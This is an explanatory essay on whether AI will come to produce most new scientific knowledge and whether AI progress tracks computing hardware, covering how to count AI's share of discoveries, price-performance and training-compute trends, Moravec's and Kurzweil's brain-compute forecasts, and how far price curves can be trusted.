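# Will AI produce most new scientific knowledge, and does AI progress follow computing hardware?

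## What the two forecasts say and how they can be tested

Two forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have circulated for decades. The first is that machines will come to produce most new scientific knowledge. The second is that AI improves at the pace of computing hardware, a pace many people know as Moore's law. Each forecast covers several different claims. For example, someone can expect AI to contribute to most scientific papers and still expect people to make nearly all the important discoveries. It is also possible to think that AI needs ever more computing power while denying that cheaper chips explain its progress. Before testing either forecast, one has to decide what would count as it coming true.

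### What machines would have to produce

Testing a forecast about "most new scientific knowledge" requires a unit for counting knowledge. Papers are the easiest to count, but a paper can be wrong or repeat what specialists already knew. A stricter method counts only correct new results, though it still gives a minor lemma the same weight as the structure of DNA. A third method weights results by importance, using citations, prizes or expert judgement. Each refinement comes closer to what people mean by knowledge, but takes more work and is easier to dispute.

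Whether AI produces most new scientific knowledge can depend entirely on what one counts. The program AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and its database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Someone who counts each structure as a result will conclude that one program has outproduced every laboratory in the field, while someone who counts papers will see a few publications by human authors. King would not call AlphaFold a scientist, because people chose its problem, selected its training data and set its measure of success.

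AI can be involved in research to different degrees. A tool performs a task that a person has set, such as a prediction or a literature search. A co-worker supplies part of the substance, perhaps a hypothesis or a step in a proof, while a person directs the work. An independent investigator picks the question, designs the tests and interprets the results. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025), a survey of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), describes the similar roles of assistant, collaborator and scientist. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, places assistants and more autonomous agents on a continuum, and finds that the line between tool, collaborator and genuine discoverer is increasingly hard to maintain.

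A machine can make discoveries on its own without producing important knowledge, or much of it. Adam, a laboratory robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and then revised the probabilities it assigned to them. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles. He is describing his own machine, though, and even by his account it worked on only one organism. A field could have several such robots and still get almost none of its knowledge from them. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a discussion of AI-assisted research in information theory, accordingly separates its description of who did what from any judgment about a result's importance or who deserves credit.

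A hypothetical field publishes 100 papers in a year, each with one result. People produce 20 of them without AI, 25 with AI as a tool and 25 with AI as a co-worker, and AI produces the other 30 independently. Checking leaves 75 results that are both correct and new: 18 from people alone, 22 from people using AI as a tool, 20 from people with an AI co-worker and 15 from independent AI. A panel then distributes 200 points for importance: 60 to people alone, 70 to people using AI as a tool, 60 to people with an AI co-worker and 10 to independent AI.

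| AI gets credit when it was | Share of papers | Share of correct new results | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least a tool | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| at least a co-worker | 55% | 47% | 35% |
| an independent investigator | 30% | 20% | 5% |

AI's share of this field in this year ranges from 5% to 80%, depending on how it is counted. Under the co-worker rule, AI has most of the papers but less than half of the correct results. A single judgment by the panel can also change the weighted share a lot. If the panel decides that one of the independent machines' results is a landmark worth another 100 points, AI's weighted share under the co-worker rule rises from 35% to 57%.

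Splitting the credit for each result would avoid the all-or-nothing rules, but the shares are hard to measure objectively. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with the help of an AI system called Co-Scientist, includes a table showing, for each piece of the work, what the system proposed, what the mathematician repaired and what the mathematician supplied alone. For the behaviour of one central quantity, the system suggested directions and the human supplied or substantially repaired the analytic arguments. The paper does not treat an estimate such as "approximately 80%" from the AI as a formal measurement, because any such figure is subjective. A field-wide share that adds up thousands of these fractions would be subjective too. A coarser test, substantive AI use, is probably more workable. A result meets this test if AI contributed to its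 content, such as a proof or the choice of problem, and not only to wording, formatting or routine code.

Two philosophical positions would raise the threshold much further. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), a sceptic can maintain that people made every joint discovery under human supervision, with AI as their tool. On that rule, only unsupervised work counts for the machines. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) contains the stronger thesis that a perfectly sound AI proof is worthless to mathematics except insofar as it stimulates mathematicians, and that the contribution is then what they make of it. If that is right, machines could prove nearly every new theorem and still produce none of the knowledge. This reading of the forecast is of little use, since no evidence could ever count in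 the machines' favour. It is also harder to believe outside mathematics, where a new drug cures patients whether or not it gives chemists new ideas. But it does suggest that one could measure how often people take up and build on what machines find.

### Moore's law, price-performance and training compute

The hardware forecast has its own ambiguity, because "hardware progress" can refer to at least three quantities.

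Moore's law, strictly, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many people use the name loosely for any steady fall in the price of computing. Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained about this in a post from the GPT-4 period: transistor density mostly reflects advances in materials and manufacturing, whereas most of the hardware gains in machine learning came from specialised chips that perform many operations in parallel. (He also forecast that AI progress was slowing or close to it, which has aged less well than the distinction.)

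Price-performance is how much computation one dollar buys. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. The estimate uses the chips' specified peak speeds, which real workloads may not reach.

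Chips can get faster without computation getting proportionally cheaper, because chip prices can rise too. By the same organisation's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, it would grow almost ten-million-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for a quantity that doubles every two years.

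What connects these quantities is simple arithmetic. The operations in a training run equal the dollars spent on computing multiplied by the operations that each dollar buys. Better algorithms then let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures that saving against an earlier date, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then. It follows that:

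growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and price-performance improves about 1.4-fold, the remaining factor of 5 / 1.4, or about 3.5, must come from something else. (Epoch AI's fitted trend for price-performance is 1.49, but its values for early 2023 and late 2025 alone imply roughly 1.4.) On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, cheaper computation accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the remaining factor of about 3.5.

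The length of a training run has to be counted separately, because price-performance as defined above measures only the speed that a dollar of chips buys. Spending reflects run length if a developer rents chips, since running them for twice as long costs twice as much. A developer who owns chips gets more operations from the same purchase by running them longer.

Using data from 2018 on, Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). On a log scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about two fifths and longer runs for a third. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They would then need still more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

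The last factor in the identity is algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it grows by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. With a factor of 3 as a working value, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, only about an eighth of that growth comes from the falling price of computation.

### What it means for AI to track hardware

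The claim that AI progress follows computing hardware also depends on what "follows" means. The most literal reading is that AI and hardware improve at the same rate. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI performance tends to improve "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". He thought access depended on price, because AI projects could not afford supercomputers and research had to wait until computing power became cheap. With roughly fixed budgets, the computing power available to a researcher rises as fast as price-performance. When spending grows 3.5 times a year, available computing power rises faster than price-performance, so AI progress cannot match both rates.

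Testing the literal claim also requires a measure of AI that can sensibly be said to double. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For software tasks at 80% success, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubled about every seven months over roughly six years. Hardware price-performance takes 1.7 years to double, about three times as long, so the literal claim fails on that comparison. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, which is much closer. However, there is no particular reason to treat task length as the natural unit of ability, and another measure could give a different result.

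On a looser reading, AI progress follows hardware if the relation between them is stable, even if they advance at different rates. Researchers call this kind of relation a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. For example, under a scaling law where every tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the error, error falls by about 7% a year if compute grows fivefold each year. Under the same law, error falls by about 1.5% a year if compute grows 1.4-fold.

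Bengio and colleagues report that such relations have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are empirical and may break down outside the range observed so far. The relations predict technical metrics, and better scores on these do not necessarily make a model more useful.

Some evidence suggests that the broader relation between training compute and ability has shifted. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. If training compute grew at its average rate, each tenfold increase went with about 20 points at the faster rate and fewer than 9 at the slower one. The shift may be partly due to inference compute,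 the operations a trained model uses while answering, which a curve of training compute leaves out.

Causal dependence is a stronger claim than either of these. Growing investment could fund both more chips and more researchers, and AI progress would then track hardware even if the researchers caused all of the progress. To distinguish causal dependence from correlation, one has to ask what would happen to AI progress if someone changed the hardware and held everything else fixed.

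In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) challenged Moravec to explain why, if computing power drives progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire everyone else. He also suspected that Moravec's examples, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, were a biased sample, drawn from fields that many researchers had avoided because progress there seemed limited by computing power. He saw no particular reason to expect progress to follow the hardware in fields limited by how much the programs knew.

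Moravec answered with a small model in the same exchange. He assumed that a baseline computer performs 100 million instructions per second, that human-level AI needs a million times that, and that the cost of computing halves each year. A thousand researchers with ordinary machines would then succeed in year 20, after twenty halvings. Firing half of them and using the savings to double the computing power of the rest would move the date to year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a machine a hundred times as powerful as the baseline, the hardware would be sufficient in year 14.

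But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the job, because discovery takes trial and error, and a lucky success requires many attempts, or "lottery tickets". He claimed only that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the circumstances of the time, and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme scenarios. Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given mix of people and machines yields. He was right. Without such a formula, we can say that computing power helps, but not how much progress depends on it.

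### Resolution criteria and back-tests

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. For example, the science forecast could count as true if substantive AI use appears in more than half of the new results that a named set of journals publishes in 2035 and that independent referees confirm. Every part of this rule is debatable, but it is specific enough to settle a bet between two people who disagree about the forecast.

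Actual forecasts are often looser. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Scientific American reported that a discovery counts as the machine's own only if the research was "fully or highly autonomous", meaning that the machine chose the questions, the experiments and the data to analyse. This is a real criterion, but someone must still judge how much human involvement "highly" allows. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, set October 2026 for grading a prediction about AI agents in science, and told readers to look for papers that credit models with validated hypotheses or experimental choices. Graders could disagree about whether one such paper is enough or hundreds are needed.

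The starting date can also cause confusion. In their chapter on AI in 2030, Bengio and colleagues say the largest models' training compute could grow 125-fold by that year in the summary, but roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. If compute grows fivefold a year, 125-fold is three years of growth (5³ = 125) and 3,000-fold is about five (5⁵ = 3,125).

To avoid waiting until 2035, forecasters also use back-tests, in which they apply a method only to past data and compare its predictions with what happened next. Epoch AI's series on chips provides a simple example. From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by 6% a year. Extending that trend from the initial value of about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar would have given a forecast of around 660 billion for the end of 2025. The actual value was about 1,400 billion, because buyers had moved to a new generation of chips.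 Within eighteen months of mid-2024, the forecast would have been off by a factor of two, even though price-performance is usually thought to grow smoothly.

A back-test is less reliable the more its design relies on knowledge of the outcome. Someone who tries twenty methods on old data and reports only the best one has tested very little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* proposes an attractive back-test for machine discovery, in which a language model is trained only on the mathematics available up to some date and its discoveries are compared with those that people went on to make.

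### Why the two forecasts belong together

If hardware sets the pace of AI, forecasters can use the hardware forecast to date the science forecast. They can estimate how much computation a machine scientist needs and extend a growth curve to the year it reaches that level, as Moravec's model does with its twenty halvings. The date depends heavily on which curve they extend. If an independent machine scientist needs a million times today's level of whatever the curve measures, price-performance, growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, would reach that level in 41 years. Training compute, growing by a factor of 5, would take between eight and nine years, and effective compute, growing by a factor of 15, about five.

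AI systems that improve algorithms would complicate this further. In the identity above, algorithmic efficiency appears as an outside factor with its own growth rate. If AI systems do more and more of the research behind it, that rate depends on how good the systems already are. If they raised the yearly gain from 3 times to 30 times at the end of the third year, the five-year wait would shrink to about four, with no change in the curves for chips and spending. Even without automation, ranking models by training compute can mislead. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

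Hardware could still determine how fast AI progresses. Researchers test algorithmic ideas by running experiments on chips, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. If large experiments are the bottleneck, a million automated researchers would have to wait for the same machines, and algorithmic progress would depend on hardware. How much that would slow them is an open empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues find minimal evidence about such feedback loops.

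Machines could become capable scientists before they produce most new scientific knowledge. Biology, chemistry and materials research require physical experiments, and cheaper computation does not make cells grow faster. Mathematical results need no laboratory, so machines could produce most new mathematics many years before they produce most new medical knowledge.

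## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating human-level AI from the price of computing

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated human-level AI in much the same way. Each estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when an affordable machine could match it. Human-level AI would arrive that year only if suitable software were ready at about the same time, so the price forecast and the AI forecast need separate tests.

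### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that it processes about ten images a second and detects edges and motion at a million points in each. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled up the retina figure by the same factor and estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

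The multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised the estimate tenfold. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Those counts would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and an answer of 10¹², so the 1988 calculation must have used other counts or made some further allowance.

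Moravec checked the result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have taken about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could play chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency independently. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded plausible too, and better algorithms have since reduced the computation needed to play at that level.

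Moravec's date also depended on price, because he argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He estimated that individual AI programs had 500 MIPS of computing power available in 1998. If a cheap machine offered roughly that much, the target was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings away. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, it would reach the target in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

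In the 1970s, Moravec had predicted much earlier dates. In 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at 10¹² operations per second by counting switching events, and thought a project on the scale of Apollo could match it in about ten years by connecting a million chips. By the end of the decade he expected a supercomputer to match it in about 20 years. His 1988 book predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he had raised the target speed tenfold and lowered the computer's price tenfold, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

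### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 to 200 times higher than Moravec's. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says the brain has a hundred trillion connections working at once and performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, or 200 per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

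Their estimates differ mostly because they disagreed about what a program had to reproduce. Moravec asked how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job as a large group of neurons. His total allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection. His figure is too high if much of that activity is biological overhead that a program can leave out, while Moravec's is too low if the details matter.

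Kurzweil also had a theory of why prices fall, which he called the "law of accelerating returns." It holds that evolutionary processes, among which he includes technology, speed up because each advance provides better tools for the next. In the 2005 appendix, he models knowledge as growing at a rate at least proportional to the speed of computation. If the speed of computers is in turn proportional to what engineers know, W, then dW/dt = kW, and knowledge grows exponentially. If k also rises, for example because the industry spends more each year, knowledge grows faster than exponentially.

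As evidence, Kurzweil says in Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine* that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. In the 2005 appendix, he extends this curve to predict that $1,000 of computing will match one brain around 2023, and one cent's worth will do so around 2037.

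Kurzweil's best-known predictions are about when abilities will arrive. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often named 2029 as the year by which an AI will match people at everything they can do. By 2045, he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which he calls the Singularity. In the 2005 timetable, cheap hardware matches the computing power of a human brain about six years before there is software that can use it.

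### Did the hardware arrive on time?

At the end of 2025, a dollar of AI chips bought about 1,400 billion bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. This unit multiplies operations by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. AI programs commonly use 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 88 trillion operations per second (1.4 × 10¹⁵ / 16 = 8.8 × 10¹³). Moravec's target was 100 trillion. Inflation has roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1998, so by this rough test, $1,000 in 1998 dollars already bought more than his target.

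This is an impressive result for a forecast made 27 years earlier, but it somewhat overstates his accuracy. Nobody can buy a $1,000 share of a data-centre chip, and the figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. It also assumes peak speed on the arithmetic the chips were designed for, whereas Moravec meant the speed of a general-purpose machine. He credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 at anything else. Still, today's AI programs consist largely of the arithmetic that AI chips do best, so the specialised figure is probably more relevant for his purpose.

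Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a device costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second, about 3,000 times less per dollar than he predicted. An expensive desktop makes the comparison harsh, but his forecast for 2023 was also too high when measured against AI chips. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by then. Epoch AI's series implies that it bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ in early 2023, nearly 300 times less.

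The date depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. The table projects forward from the end of 2025 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year. The ranges in brackets use the ends of that rate's confidence interval.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Source of the estimate | When $1,000 of AI chips reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec, 1974 | before 2023 |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | before 2023 |
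| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2037 (2035–2041) |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2039 (2036–2043) |

Making the brain estimate ten times larger delays the date by almost six years. With yearly doubling, as Kurzweil expected, the delay would be just over three years.

The yearly doubling of computing per dollar did not last, according to *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace, 2017). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, checked recent prices using the theoretical performance of graphics processors and a large collection of benchmark results. She found that computing was becoming ten times cheaper about every twelve years, compared with about every four years over the previous couple of decades. The doubling time had therefore risen from 1.2 years to 3.6. She called the finding tentative because her sources conflicted and some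 of the new prices looked lower than the old trend predicted, which may point to a faulty conversion between measures.

Since 2023, AI chips have improved faster than the 2017 figures would suggest, with a doubling time of 1.7 years. But they are specialised products, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is a recovery and how much comes from a change in what people measure. On any of these figures, the price of computing has kept falling exponentially, as Kurzweil expected. He also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and so far it has not.

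### How far ahead can a price curve be trusted?

One success and one failure provide little evidence about whether the method works, so researchers have back-tested price curves on many technologies at once. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then back-tested several formulas from many different starting dates.

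The two most relevant formulas here are a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Theodore Wright, an engineer, proposed the second for aircraft in 1936. Under his law, each doubling of the total made so far cuts the cost by the same percentage. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

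They perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 20%, cost is proportional to production raised to the power −0.5, so every doubling of production cuts cost by 29%. With such data, nobody can tell whether time or production lowers the cost.

If growth in chip production stalled, Moore's law would predict that prices keep falling as before, while Wright's law would predict that they fall more slowly. Data on the 62 technologies cannot show which law is right, because their annual production seldom shrank. If Wright's law is right, AI partly drives hardware progress, because demand for AI increases chip production, which makes chips cheaper.

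Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they are made. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to project that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The extra ten years increased the expected error from a factor of two to about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and no later year undoes the shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ the number of years ahead, then:

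expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, and it dominates at long range because even a small error in the slope adds to the forecast error every year. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) corrects for estimating K from limited data.

Farmer and Lafond report a typical yearly shock of 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, a common kind of computer memory, both in natural logarithms. With the full data for each, 37 and 36 yearly changes, the formula gives these typical errors:

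| Years ahead | Transistor cost wrong by a factor of | DRAM cost wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 18 |

Given how fast these products improved, the 30-year errors equal about three and a half years of progress for transistors and six and a half for memory. That is quite good for predicting when a machine will reach a given price, but choosing between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power moves the predicted date of human-level AI by more than a decade.

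These errors are probably too small, because the simple formula ignores that shocks in the data tend to persist from one year to the next. A change of trend can cause larger errors. Someone who had extended Grace's older pace for ten years would have expected computing to become about 320 times cheaper. At the slower pace it would have become only 7 times cheaper, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 46. Farmer and Lafond include past changes of trend in their tests and conclude that these are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. However, they tested only the 53 of their 66 technologies that had clearly improved, and a forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will keep improving. They also found that fast-improving technologies, such as computing, are less predictable on average.

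### Whether ability followed

These tests all concern costs, and none shows that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will do what a brain does.

In an early test, two expensive machines each exceeded one of Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, but neither brought human-level AI. In 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations per second, his 1988 estimate. Some years later, the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* rated a $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer above 10¹⁴, his 1998 estimate.

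Moravec had already answered this by predicting that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power within a decade but that their owners would use them for physics, since nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He argued that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers were stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS, even as computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. To show that more computing power made a different kind of software practical, he pointed to programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS they relied on features that programmers had designed by hand, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

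John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought instead that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The record since 1998 supports Moravec more than McCarthy, since the successful systems have used far more computation than McCarthy's machines could provide. But it does not support Moravec's price threshold. He expected AI to wait until computing power equal to a brain's cost $1,000, whereas companies bought data centres full of expensive chips and spread the cost over millions of users. His forecast left out the rapid growth in budgets, which brought large-scale AI forward.

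Moravec's threshold also covers only the computing power needed to run a finished program. He knew that training would take more, and suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. Ajeya Cotra's later "biological anchors" forecasts centre on training compute.

As of October 2026, $1,000 of chips roughly matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but no $1,000 computer can do everything a person can. This doesn't yet refute him, because he expected human-level abilities to take longer than human-level hardware. He compared human skills to a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic had flooded first, chess and theorem proving were next, and the peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century,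 by about 2048. Kurzweil expects computers to reach general human ability by 2029.

### Grading Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's many predictions with earlier dates offer some evidence about his judgement. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised volunteers to grade those in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each grader a separately randomised list. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong allowed two extra years and told the graders not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt and not to mark down trivial ones. Volunteers on the site Youtopia graded the statements separately and could choose which ones to assess.

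For 2019, Armstrong used 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Verdict | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

The 2019 figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Graders called 52% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 plainly false. They rejected his predictions of three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch, but largely accepted his prediction that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

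Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 far more generously, counting 102 of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Whether he was an acceptable forecaster is hard to check, because nobody graded a rival's predictions in the same way. The predictions are also not independent. As a commenter on the results pointed out, someone could turn a single belief about Moore's law into dozens of predictions that succeed or fail together.

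Another commenter's informal impression was that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, had generally done much better. This is surprising because Kurzweil's critics had mostly expected software to fall short of his predictions.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case that software would hold AI back. They argued that Kurzweil's timetable required scientific understanding of the brain to accelerate massively, and they saw no sign of that happening. They expected a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge as they learn more about a natural system as intricate as the brain, and each further step becomes harder. They argued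 that faster computers would not remove this obstacle, because running existing software faster does not make it more intelligent.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the argument that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The conclusion follows only if all three are too slow.

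Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He sets out his main argument against the brake in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to another critic. The brain's design must fit in the genome, which contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once its repetitions are removed, so Kurzweil considers the design about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, arguing that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify 100 billion neurons individually, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning then shapes.

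The genome argument shows that a compact starting design for an intelligent learner exists, but not that people can find one quickly, since a short program can be extremely hard to discover. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and the brain it builds needs years of experience.

Developments since 2011 have weakened an assumption that Kurzweil shared with Allen and Greaves, that intelligent software would come largely from learning how the brain works. Kurzweil expected engineers to succeed this way, while Allen and Greaves doubted they could learn enough in time. Developers of large language models instead applied fairly simple learning procedures to vast amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. This approach is closest to building intelligence from scratch, and it avoided much of the complexity that Allen and Greaves had described. It also made the amount of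 computation used in training more important than the speed of the brain, and gave forecasters a new quantity to extrapolate.

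## Forecasts from training compute, 2018 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a machine as fast as a brain would become cheap. From 2018, many forecasters looked instead at how much computation developers used to train their largest models. That amount can grow much faster than chips get cheaper, but only while someone is willing to pay for the increase.

### The 2018 trend and its expected end

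OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. OpenAI assumed that the processors ran at a third of their peak speed and multiplied that by the training time to get about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used 1,860 petaflop/s-days to teach itself the board game Go.

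A later version, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, extends the series back to 1959. From then until 2012, the training compute behind notable results doubled about every two years, roughly following Moore's law, as Moravec's argument assumed. After 2012 it grew much faster, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. The slope of the trend depends heavily on its last point, AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Compute was also a poor guide to a result's importance. OpenAI estimated that training the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

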